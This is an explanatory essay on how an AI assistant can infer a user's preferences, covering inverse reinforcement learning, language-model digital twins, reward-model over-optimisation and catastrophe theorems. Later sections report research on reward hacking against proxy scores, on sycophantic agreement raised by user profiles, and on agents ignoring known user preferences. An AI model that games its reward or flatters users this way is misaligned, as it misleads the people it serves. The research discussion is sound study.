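To pick a question, the program calculates each question's expected information gain. This is the uncertainty in its prediction of the answer, minus the average uncertainty that would remain if it were given the true objective. Suppose Ana always answers accurately. Working out which of the three amounts is right takes 1.58 bits of information. Asking whether she would accept a non-refundable ticket for a $60 discount yields 0.92 bits on average, since she would say yes only if her dislike were $0. Asking about a $500 discount yields nothing, because she would accept it in every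 case. Asking her to choose between two identical flights also yields nothing, because her answer would be just as hard to predict however much she disliked non-refundable fares.

A question about a $200 discount would also yield 0.92 bits but would be less useful for the ticket on offer. If Ana said yes, her dislike could still be $0 or $100, so the assistant wouldn't know whether to accept a $60 discount. The rule measures how much the assistant learns about Ana. It doesn't account for how much the answer improves the next purchase or determine whether to interrupt her.

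Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on simulated users choosing from 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a grid navigation task. They measured how much worse the program's choices were than the best possible ones in new situations. At first, asking a user to pick from the full set of objectives worked better than asking them to pick from small, randomly chosen sets. But the small sets worked better after as few as five questions, because they revealed how users ranked options other than their favourite. Selecting the most informative sets worked substantially better than choosing them at random.

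The simulated users made choices by the same formula, and with the same amount of noise, that the program used to interpret those choices. Mindermann and colleagues had not yet tested the method on real people, who might find it hard to compare two objectives when they dislike both.

The method also cannot learn about a feature that is absent from the training situations. The flights on Ana's screen were all refundable, so no question about them could reveal what she thinks of non-refundable fares. The assistant would have to show her other flights, and its developers would need to have thought that refunds might matter.

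If the assistant's list of features contains only fare and travel time, the two tickets differ only by $60 in its model. It has no uncertainty about refunds to resolve, so it buys the cheaper one. A program can be very certain and still have the wrong list. In one of Mindermann and colleagues' tests, the users' true objectives depended on combinations of features. When the program assumed that each feature counted separately, it narrowed the candidate objectives to a few but chose badly in new situations. Using raw data instead of a list of features can help, as it did in the harder lava test, but only if the data contain the relevant difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected their method to fail if, for example, the robot had only the colour values of each terrain, because a simple weighting of colours was unlikely to represent the true objective.

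### Separating goals from mistakes

Even with a complete list of features, behaviour alone does not reveal what someone wants. Suppose that Ana always pays $60 more for a refundable ticket. At least three explanations fit:

| What Ana wants | How she chooses | What she buys |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility, at up to $100 | She picks the best option | Refundable |
| The lowest fare | She reliably picks the worst option | Refundable |
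| Nothing in particular | She buys refundable tickets out of habit | Refundable |

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is general. It calls whatever turns a person's goals into behaviour a planner. For any goal, one can define a planner that ignores the goal and outputs exactly what the person does, so every goal is compatible with everything she does. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes perfect knowledge of what she would do in every situation.

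Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes a goal and a planner together. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds only two minus signs, so the explanation that a person wants the opposite of what we think, and always fails to get it, is about as simple as the one we had in mind. Explanations with no real goal, such as pure habit, are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, based on informal arguments, that a realistic explanation is longer because it has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is and when it applies. The results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language.

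The same ambiguity can arise with a fully rational person when her beliefs are unknown. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player with a strong hand calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect his hand to be even better.

All three explanations in the table predict that Ana will buy the refundable ticket, so we can predict her choice without knowing which is right. The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the general point that when two theories will always make the same predictions, we can use either one to predict. But an assistant meant to serve her goals should buy the refundable ticket if she values flexibility, and the cheaper one if she wants the lowest fare. To infer from her purchases what she would endorse on reflection, it has to decide which purchases were mistakes.

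### A wrong model of how people choose

In practice, researchers avoid the problem by assuming that people choose fairly well, so their results depend on how accurate that assumption is. Skalse and Abate proved in their 2022 paper that the strictest behavioural model, under which people always choose a best action, tolerates no error. Boltzmann rationality is more robust. If a person takes the best action more often than any other, and takes every action at least occasionally, a program that assumes Boltzmann rationality and has enough data will still find a reward function that leads to the right actions in the setting where it observed her.

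Systematic mistakes break this condition. Suppose a website lists one airline's flight at $220 and adds $60 for a bag at checkout, while another airline charges $250 with the bag included. Ana needs a bag, but she always picks the flight listed at $220 and ends up paying $280. A program that assumes she compared the totals will infer that she would pay at least $30 extra to fly with the first airline, and each further booking will strengthen that inference.

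Most behavioural models include a discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it arrives one step later. Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that if the program's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to resemble the true one. The same holds for slight errors about how likely each action is to lead to each result, but an error in β does no harm in their analysis.

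A small error in the discount factor can matter a great deal. Suppose a program assumes a factor of 0.9 per year. Losing 90 points now and gaining 100 in a year then cancel out, because 0.9 × 100 = 90. The program could add this pair, or a pair a million times larger, to its inferred reward function and still fit the person's behaviour perfectly. If her real factor is 0.91, the pair is worth +1 point, or +1 million in the larger version, which could outweigh everything she actually cares about.

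These results cover the worst case and do not show that typical errors are large. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible reward functions might remove the troublesome ones, as long as the true one remains. A model of Ana's bookings with weights only for fare and travel time cannot represent huge gains and losses that cancel out. The danger is probably greater for a flexible model of decisions with effects over many years, such as those about her career or savings.

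A program can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and colleagues showing that this is catastrophic in some cases. Ana's assistant could easily make this mistake by wrongly recording that non-refundable fares were on the screen when she asked for the cheapest flight. Its estimate for the non-refundable ticket would then rise from −$107 to +$11, and it would buy a ticket she may strongly dislike.

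### How far extra assumptions and evidence help

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Since Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to people as well as machines, people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would be sufficient to infer what a person wants.

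If we make the modest assumption that Ana doesn't reliably choose what she likes least, we can rule out the explanation that she wants the lowest fare. Varied evidence can then show whether she values flexibility or is acting out of habit. If she switches to the non-refundable ticket when the discount reaches $150, she is probably weighing the money against something.

Skalse and Abate's review in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives some support for this approach. Cao and colleagues showed that combining behaviour from several environments makes the reward function less ambiguous, although they assumed a particular behavioural model. Chan and colleagues found in experiments that more accurate behavioural models reduced the error in the inferred reward, so improving an imperfect model can still help. Attempts to learn people's biases from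 data have gone less well. Shah and colleagues tried learning the behavioural model and the reward function in separate steps, and concluded that this caused significant practical problems.

Mistaken beliefs are harder to handle. Suppose Ana thinks she has a 30 per cent chance of cancelling her trip. With a $240 non-refundable ticket, she would expect to lose 0.3 × $240 = $72, so paying $60 more for a refundable one makes sense. If she has cancelled only one trip in twenty, the expected loss is $12. More bookings would show how much extra she will pay for a refundable ticket, but not whether she overestimates the risk or hates losing money. The assistant could ask her how likely she is to cancel. If she said 30 per cent, it could show her the record and let her choose again.

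That works because almost everyone agrees that a wrong estimate is a mistake. People agree less about other choices. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If Ana said that she knew she rarely cancelled but still wanted to pay $60 for peace of mind, some people would call this a bias and others a preference. Her assistant would need to decide which it was before it could infer what she wants, and it could not decide that from any record of her bookings.

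## Simulating a person with a language model

Ana's assistant learns weights for fare and travel time from her past bookings, but these don't help it pick a hotel or reply to a conference organiser. A digital twin can at least attempt these tasks. It is a language model given data about one person and instructed to answer new questions as that person would.

Developers usually simulate a person without fitting the language model to that person. They collect material about the person, such as an interview transcript or answers to a long survey, and put it in the prompt before the new question. Because the model doesn't change, it can answer as Ana in one call and as her colleague in the next.

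A fitted model of Ana contains only what her choices (and perhaps other people's) revealed about a fixed list of features. A twin also draws on what the language model learned in training, so it can answer questions about things she never mentioned. If her transcript doesn't mention hotels, the twin will still name one, but the answer will be a guess based on people in general or people like her, and it will look the same as an answer based on something she said. The twin also has no explicit value, such as "$25 per hour", that she could inspect and correct. Companies still want twins for market research and for negotiating on someone's behalf, and researchers have tried similar methods for patients who cannot speak and for privacy decisions.

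### Two hours of interview

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 US adults. An AI voice interviewer spoke to each person for about two hours about their life story and their views on social issues. The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, took a personality test, and played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with someone else. Two weeks later they repeated these tasks so the researchers could report normalised accuracy, which is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own two-week consistency.

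The 2024 twins, which ran on GPT-4o according to the news site The Decoder, scored 0.85 on the social survey. For a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and added twins built from survey answers. They left the questions being tested out of the survey material and dropped test questions that overlapped substantially with the interview.

| Task | Same answer for everyone | Demographics only | Interview | Interview and survey | Person's own retest |
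|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social survey: answers matched | 59.3% | 60.4% | 69.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality: average error on a 1–5 scale | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Economic games: average error on a 0–1 scale | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

On the social survey, dividing accuracy by the retest figure gives about 0.87 for the interview twins and 0.92 for those with both sources. Always giving the most common answer would score 0.75, so it is more informative to measure the improvement over that baseline. People's own consistency is 20.2 percentage points above it. Using demographics gains 1.1 of those points, using the interview gains 10.1, and using the interview and survey together gains 13.5, or two thirds.

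That is a much larger personal effect than Eldagla and colleagues found in comparisons of chatbot answers, probably because people differ more about religion and politics than about what makes a good answer. The transcripts stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers randomly deleted 80 per cent of each transcript, with accuracy falling from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Bullet-point summaries scored 68.7 per cent, so the facts seem to matter more than the person's way of speaking.

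In the games, no prompted twin beat the average choice by more than 0.01 at predicting what people chose, which is a reason for caution about predicting purchases. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves but not how their values translate into behaviour when money is at stake. The survey and the personality test are self-reports too, so the twins succeeded only at predicting what people say about themselves from other things they have said. If Ana tells an interviewer that she is trying to fly less and then buys the cheap flight, her twin could be a poor guide to her choices, though perhaps a better one to what she would endorse on reflection.

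### The same people, new questions

Twin-2K-500, a public dataset from Olivier Toubia and colleagues, contains survey answers from 2,058 US adults to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. Simulated participants, or "twins", built from these answers with GPT-4.1-mini predicted held-out answers with about 72 per cent accuracy, or 88 per cent of the participants' own consistency. This first test did not compare the twins with simpler predictors.

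Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), including Toubia, added those comparisons in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same participants to 19 new studies and registered the plan for each in advance. The studies measured 164 outcomes, ranging from attitudes towards hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation, and 1,784 people took part in at least one study. GPT-4.1, acting as each participant's twin, then answered the same questions.

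To measure accuracy, the researchers divided the difference between the person's answer and the twin's answer by the scale's range, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the participants' answers across participants.

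| What the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins beat random answers by 0.119, but the model achieved 0.105 of that without knowing anything about the person. The difference between the full twins and the demographic ones was not statistically significant. (The correlation without personal data is above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

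A model can have high accuracy without distinguishing between people. Suppose ten travellers rate their enjoyment of flying from 1 to 7, and five answer 3 and five answer 5. A model that predicts 4 for everyone is always one point off, so its accuracy is 0.83. If the travellers' own retest accuracy is 0.90, the model's normalised accuracy is 0.93. A second model that predicts 4 for those who answered 3 and 6 for those who answered 5 is also always one point off, so it has the same accuracy, but it separates the two groups perfectly. For a similar reason, 500 answers improved the mega-study's correlations more than its accuracy. Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins have some ability to sort people but very little ability to reproduce a particular person's answer.

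An assistant that serves only Ana doesn't need to rank her against other travellers. But if it would give the same answer for anyone, the interview has added nothing, and the assistant shouldn't present the answer as hers.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then described five patterns in the errors. Park and colleagues tested for similar patterns in their 2026 revision.

| Distortion | Mega-study twins (GPT-4.1) | Interview-and-survey twins (Claude Opus 5.5) |
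|---|---|---|
| Insufficient individuation | Closer to a model with no personal data than to the person | Matched the person on 73% of answers and a model with no personal data on 64% |
| Stereotyping | Closer to a demographics-only model than to the person | Agreed with the person more often than with a demographic prediction, by 3.6 points |
| Representation bias | More accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate politics and religious attendance | Gaps by education and income no larger than in people's own retests |
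| Ideological bias | More trusting of people and more favourable to technology | Almost no left–right slant |
| Hyper-rationality | Better informed and more rational than the person | No better than a demographics-only model |

Insufficient individuation also makes twins too similar to one another. In the mega-study, their answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Ideological bias covers more than party politics. The twins' answers were more accepting of algorithmic hiring, and more favourable to regulating hidden fees, than those of their human counterparts. Park and colleagues' left–right test doesn't measure a slant towards technology, so the improvement in that row may be narrower than it looks.

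Ana overlooks baggage fees, so she sometimes picks the flight that costs more in total. A hyper-rational twin would predict that she compares the totals and picks the cheaper flight. That prediction would be wrong about her choice, though it may match what she would approve of once she saw the bill. Peng and colleagues suggest that twins may be more useful as well-informed advisers than as copies of people. This seems reasonable, as long as nobody treats the advice as evidence of what Ana thinks.

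Twins can also reproduce a human bias just because the model's training data describes it. The mega-study's twins tended strongly to stick with the default option in a classic published experiment, but not in a newly designed one. Tests that rely on famous experiments may therefore overstate how closely twins resemble people.

### How much of the person is missing

The weak correlations could mean that people answer erratically, in which case no model could do much better. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested this by separating each answer into the average person's answer and the individual's deviation from it. Suppose travellers rate the importance of refundable tickets at 60 out of 100 on average, and Ana rates it at 80, a deviation of 20 points. If she rates everything about 5 points higher than other people do, 5 of those points reflect a general habit and 15 are specific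 to refundable tickets.

Twin-2K-500 included some questions twice, which let Ahn and colleagues estimate that about 61 per cent of the variation in deviations was stable across the two occasions. Of those 61 points, 55 were specific to the question and only 6 came from general habits. The twins recovered about a tenth of the stable question-specific part, whereas the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent. Most of what the twins missed was therefore a lasting feature of the person. This is a reason for Ana's assistant to store her answers and reuse them when the same question comes up, before consulting a twin. Stored answers don't help with questions she has never answered, which is the main reason to build a twin.

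Ahn and colleagues also compared twins and similar models with a predictor that gives everyone the average of other people's answers. The average was more accurate in all four datasets they examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In their reconstruction of the original Twin-2K-500 test, it reached 92.6 per cent of people's own retest accuracy, while the twins reached 89.0 per cent. This result undermines claims based on normalised accuracy, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the average requires other people's answers to the same question, which Ana's assistant will often not have.

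The survey records contained some of the missing information. In Twin-2K-500, a simple regression that used the same records and learned from other participants' answers to each question accounted for 15.4 per cent of the variation in deviations, compared with 5.3 per cent for the twins.

Training the language model further on people's answers, known as fine-tuning, has had mixed results. In the mega-study, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 answers gave answers almost as varied as people's. But it recovered less of what was specific to each person than the ordinary version did, so varied answers alone don't show that a model has captured individual differences. Park and colleagues had more success when they fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, which raised its accuracy on the social survey from 69.0 to 75.2 per cent. Unlike the mega-study's model, however, theirs had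 learned from other participants' answers to the same questions. An assistant facing a new kind of decision is closer to the mega-study's position.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how correlation was calculated. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues calculated it across questions for each person, while the mega-study calculated it across people for each question. Suppose travellers on average give 6 out of 7 to checking in online, 4 to window seats and 2 to long layovers, and Ana gives 6, 5 and 1. A model that predicts the averages for everyone has a correlation of 0.94 with Ana's ratings across the three questions. But on each question it predicts the same rating for every traveller, so its predictions don't distinguish her from anyone else.

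Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both kinds of correlation from the same twins, using the Twin-2K-500 data. The correlations across questions were medium to large, but most of those across people were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance.

A score of 0.85 looks impressive compared with a person's own consistency, but much less so compared with the baseline of 0.75 from guessing the most common answer. The two accuracy measures also differ. On the social survey, the twin had to pick exactly the same option as the person, and random guessing scored 35 per cent. The mega-study gave credit for near misses, so random answers scored 63 per cent, which left less room for any method to stand out.

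These points don't explain everything, because Park and colleagues' 2026 twins beat the most common answer by 13.5 points, which a model that ignored the person could not do. The remaining difference probably depends largely on how closely the test questions resemble the material about each person. An interview about someone's life and opinions bears directly on survey questions about family, religion and politics. Personality scores and reasoning puzzles are much less relevant to whether someone minds an algorithm screening job applicants. Ahn and colleagues found the same contrast within Twin-2K-500. On ten questions about which policies people support, the twins recovered 13.4 points of the question-specific variation, and on the 29 other questions only 0.4, although people's answers were about equally stable in both sets of questions.

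Other follow-ups fit this explanation. Zhang and Ma found that answers related to the Big Five personality traits predicted people's responses on a Big Five test almost as well as the entire record did. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, and tested them on 183 held-out questions from the same survey. The best accuracy was 78.8 per cent, with Gemma 4, and the best correlation across people was 0.59, with Qwen 3, three times the mega-study's average. These are the best results among 60 combinations of model and method, which inflates them somewhat, but the gap is too large for that to be the main reason. A survey that covers jobs, households and spending contains many answers that help predict one another.

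Twins do worse when the subject is new. Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, interviewed office workers about how they work, then asked their twins to judge ideas for new AI products. The twins matched the overall spread of opinions but failed to reproduce the opinions of the individual workers they were based on.

Text a person wrote for other purposes seems to be a poor substitute for their answers to questions on the subject. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral people's Facebook posts and had the models complete a personality questionnaire as each person. The models did not consistently predict people's answers better with the posts than without them, and predictions were worst for people with very high or very low scores. When given a person's actual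 trait scores instead, GPT-4 could produce fairly consistent answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. Inferring traits from posts therefore seems harder for the models than answering in line with traits they are given.

Newer models have not clearly closed the gap. Peng and colleagues also tried models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off did best overall, with an average correlation of 0.23. Zhang and Ma repeated the Twin-2K-500 tasks with six other models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, and got accuracies of 67.8 to 72.0 per cent, no real improvement on the original. However, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 human biases, while the others reproduced 5 to 7. Neither team tested Claude Opus 5.5, so it is unclear how much of Park and colleagues' better result comes from the model and how much from the questions.

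If the questions matter as much as they appear to, the developers of Ana's twin would do better to ask her ten minutes of questions about hotels than to add another hour of her life story. They could then hide some of her hotel answers from the twin and check whether it predicts them better than a twin given only her age, job and city. They would need to test the twin on hotels she has paid for to find out whether it also predicts her spending.

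## Errors that appear when a system searches for approval

Researchers chose the questions they used to test twins and reward models. Ana's assistant faces a harder test when it looks for a hotel in Vienna. It scores every hotel and books the one with the highest score. That score is usually too high, even if the model's errors average zero over all the hotels. A hotel can reach the top because it suits Ana or because the model overestimates it, so picking the highest score favours overestimated hotels.

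Suppose the assistant scores 100 hotels. Their true values to Ana follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's errors are independent of those values and have the same spread. The predicted scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) = 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's predicted score is about 2.5 × 1.41 = 3.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for what such a winner is really worth:

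expected true value = predicted value × V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the true values, and E is the variance of the errors. The average option has a value of 0. Here V and E are equal, so the top-scoring hotel is worth half its score, or about 1.8. The best hotel on the list is worth about 2.5.

An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this. If Ana always chose the better of two random hotels from the list, the model would predict her choice 75 per cent of the time. But if one unit is worth €50, the top-scoring hotel looks €177 better than average and is only €89 better. If Ana already has a room she knows is €100 better than average, the assistant will cancel it to book the top-scoring hotel, leaving her €11 worse off on average. Halving every score would prevent this mistake but wouldn't help the assistant find a better hotel, because the ranking would stay the same.

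With 10,000 hotels, the winner's predicted score rises to 5.4 and its true value to 2.7. The gap between them is larger, but Ana still gets a better hotel, so selection error alone doesn't explain how more searching could do harm.

### How more search can do harm

Errors can appear because a longer search finds options unlike any the person has judged. Suppose one listing in 1,000 is a €15 bed in a shared dormitory. Ana has never booked one, but the model has learned that she likes low prices, so it scores the bed above every ordinary hotel, even though its true value to her is −3.

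| Listings searched | Chance of finding a dormitory bed | Average true value of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −1.1 |

The average rises at first because the assistant finds better hotels, then falls because it finds a dormitory bed. A test on random pairs would barely detect this, since only one pair in 500 would include a dormitory bed.

A search can also find options that please the judge without serving her. A hotel with beautiful photographs and thin walls may get Ana's enthusiastic approval on the booking page and a bad night's sleep afterwards. Here the model may be predicting her approval correctly. More ratings from the booking page would reduce the other errors, but they would make this one worse, because the model would get better at finding attractive photographs. (A system might also raise her approval by changing what she wants,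 which is a separate problem.)

### Over-optimisation experiments

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the rise and fall. Human ratings cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human judge with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on pairs of answers that the gold model had compared. A language model then generated up to 60,000 answers to a prompt, and the researchers checked how the gold model scored the answer that a proxy had scored highest.

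As the number of answers grew, the gold score rose and then fell. It followed this formula:

gain in gold score = d × (α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here n is the number of answers, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. A gain that peaked at 100 answers would reach zero at about five million. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a different curve, when they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on the proxy. They point out that independent, normally distributed errors, like those in the hotel calculation, cannot make the gain fall, so some other kind of error must have contributed.

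Larger proxies and more training data gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance, so one person's answers alone may be too few to train such a network. The experiments couldn't detect answers that a judge would like but that wouldn't benefit her, because the gold model's score was defined as the truth.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that later work showed improvement followed by decline to be inevitable for a broad class of methods that pick the best of many samples. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain from search grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the data and K measures how far the search moves the system from its original behaviour. For picking the best of n answers,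 K is about ln n − 1. Once K exceeds log M, further search brings no benefit and may do harm. Going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 doubles log M but raises the maximum gain by only about 41 per cent.

In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, this formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in results. The theory behind it assumes that the values of different options are unrelated, so comparing two hotels gives no information about a third. Ana's flight model has only two weights, and each booking informs its predictions for all flights, so it may support more search than the theory suggests.

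### Personal models under search

In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) tested search guided by a personal reward model. Their system generated up to 30 versions of a text, such as a product review, in a user's style, and a reward model selected one. They measured true quality by how closely the words matched what the user had written. They compared a shared reward model, trained on everyone's data, with a separate model for each user.

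They define two failure rates. The collapse rate is the share of users for whom the correlation between the model's scores and true quality is below 0.1. For these users, the model gives nearly every text the same score. The reward-hacking rate is the share of requests for which the correlation is negative, so the model tends to give worse texts higher scores.

On product reviews, the personal models had a slightly higher average correlation than the shared model, 0.43 against 0.40. But the personal models collapsed for five of the dataset's only 20 users, while the shared model collapsed for none and picked better texts overall. On titles for scholarly papers, the reward-hacking rate was 37 per cent for the personal models and 46 per cent for the shared one. "Hacking" may be too strong a term for a negative correlation, since a model that scored texts at random would have one about half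 the time.

Collapse was more common among users whose candidate texts were all of similar quality, which gave the model little to learn from. Zhang and He's remedy is to have the model output a variance as well as a score, and to train it with this penalty:

penalty = ½ ln(variance) + (error)² / (2 × variance)

When an example is hard to predict, the model can raise its variance, which reduces the example's influence on the scores. An error of 0.4 influences the score with a strength of 0.4 / 0.04 = 10 if the variance is 0.04, but only 2.5 if it is 0.16. The logarithm penalizes high variance, so the model can't use it everywhere. The variance is used only during training, because the system picks a text by its score alone.

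Across five writing tasks, this change reduced the personal models' average collapse rate from 15 per cent to zero and their average reward-hacking rate from 25 to 6 per cent. With 30 candidates, the new models closed between 51 and 84 per cent of the gap to a perfect judge, depending on the task. These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose the users with the longest histories, and matching someone's past wording is only a rough measure of what they would like. A search over 30 texts is also too small to show how the models would perform with thousands.

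### Learning the wrong feature

Search also finds options that have only one of two features that usually go together. Suppose the hotels Ana has liked were all quiet and highly rated by guests. A model based on guest ratings will predict her choices among similar hotels as well as one based on quietness. But a set of 2,000 hotels may include a party hostel with a rating of 9.8, which a system would book if it used the first model but not if it used the second.

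*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models learn a user's values or style preferences. The researchers showed a model 5, 20 or 40 choices by an invented user between two AI tools. In one set of examples, the user always chose the tool that avoided harm and adapted to its users over the one that corrected past errors and behaved the same with everyone, so the value and the style predicted the choices equally well. The researchers then swapped the styles, making the tool that avoided harm behave the same with everyone, and asked the model which tool the user would choose.

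Across nine models, the answer followed the value only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. More examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25 per cent, and telling them to follow the underlying value raised it only to 33 per cent.

The forum post *Do LLMs Learn Our Preferences or Just Our Behaviors?*, which discusses this NeurIPS 2025 paper, notes that the models chose correctly when told which option stood for which value, so the difficulty seems to lie in working out the value from examples. But the examples were ambiguous, since a person who always picks adaptive tools may simply like adaptive tools. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction, and they describe their perfect overlap between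 value and style as a worst case. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3. The result is good evidence that the tested models favoured surface features when the examples fit either explanation, but it doesn't show how often that would mislead an assistant with more varied evidence.

A system can also have good evidence about a person and not use it. *PMRecBench* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gave shopping and film agents a user's real rating history and a request with pictures, such as a request for clothing with the pattern shown in a photograph. Each agent ranked 30 items. One fitted the request and had later been rated highly by the user. Five others also fitted the request, but the user had disliked them or never rated them.

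With the history alone, the agents usually ranked the liked item above those five. Adding the request made them do so less often, by about 4 to 8 percentage points, although it improved the ranking overall. All six items fitted the request, so it gave no reason to reorder them. The researchers examined 125 failures. The agent had misread the request in 20.8 per cent of them. In 58.4 per cent, it had read the request correctly but ranked by the request alone, often by picking whatever looked most like the photograph. Some agents noticed that their ranking conflicted with the user's preferences and kept it anyway.

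Some of the five may be items the user would have liked but never came across, so these figures are approximate. Still, they suggest that improving Ana's personal value model won't help much if the search agent ignores it. Her assistant could instead use her request to filter the hotels and her personal value model to rank the rest.

### Flattery

A personal value model can help an assistant serve Ana, but it can also help the assistant tell her what she wants to hear. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a user's claim, preference or view of themselves when the context calls for correction or doubt. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to invite such agreement, each tailored to an invented user, and sent them to 14 language models.

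Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Another user's profile made little difference, so the increase depended on the profile matching the user. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Because the users were invented and the messages were written to elicit inappropriate agreement, these figures measure how sensitive the models are to profiles, not how often assistants flatter people in real use.

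Other studies report mostly similar results. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles were associated with further increases in agreement, although a profile did not increase agreement in Llama 4 Scout, and user context did not increase it in GPT 5.1. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that systems that extract and store memories deviated from correct answers more than systems that reread the chat history, and that the extraction step contributed substantially. This is possibly because a stored note such as "believes short connections are safe" keeps Ana's opinion but leaves out the doubts she expressed in conversation.

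Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only weak support, in three datasets of human judgments, for the common explanation that systems flatter because people reward flattery when they compare answers. In one dataset, HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5 per cent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent. In Community Alignment, the two figures were nearly equal. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. But when users made mistaken moral claims, people voting on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A model fitted to one person's quick ratings could therefore learn to flatter her if she rewards flattery, even if most people don't.

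### A theorem about fixed objectives

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask what happens when a very capable agent pursues an imperfect objective without any limit. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. Their theorem gives a minimum for how much information about a person's true preferences a proxy objective must contain to be safe:

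information ≥ (1 / attainability) × D

Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Attainability is the highest of these probabilities. D measures the difference between the lowest acceptable performance and what the agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary objective. For example, if the lowest acceptable performance is 0.5 and the agent would achieve 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If attainability is at most one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits. A choice between two options provides at most one bit, so Ana would have to make at least 2.3 million comparisons.

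The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The agent knows its environment and fully maximises the proxy, and the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about that environment. The values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about similar ones. A second version lets outcomes within a cluster share a value, but Marklund and colleagues argue that the information required would still be enormous. The theorem also requires that acting at random be much safer than skilfully pursuing an arbitrary goal, which is plausible for an agent that could reshape the world, but not for one that can only choose among listed hotel rooms.

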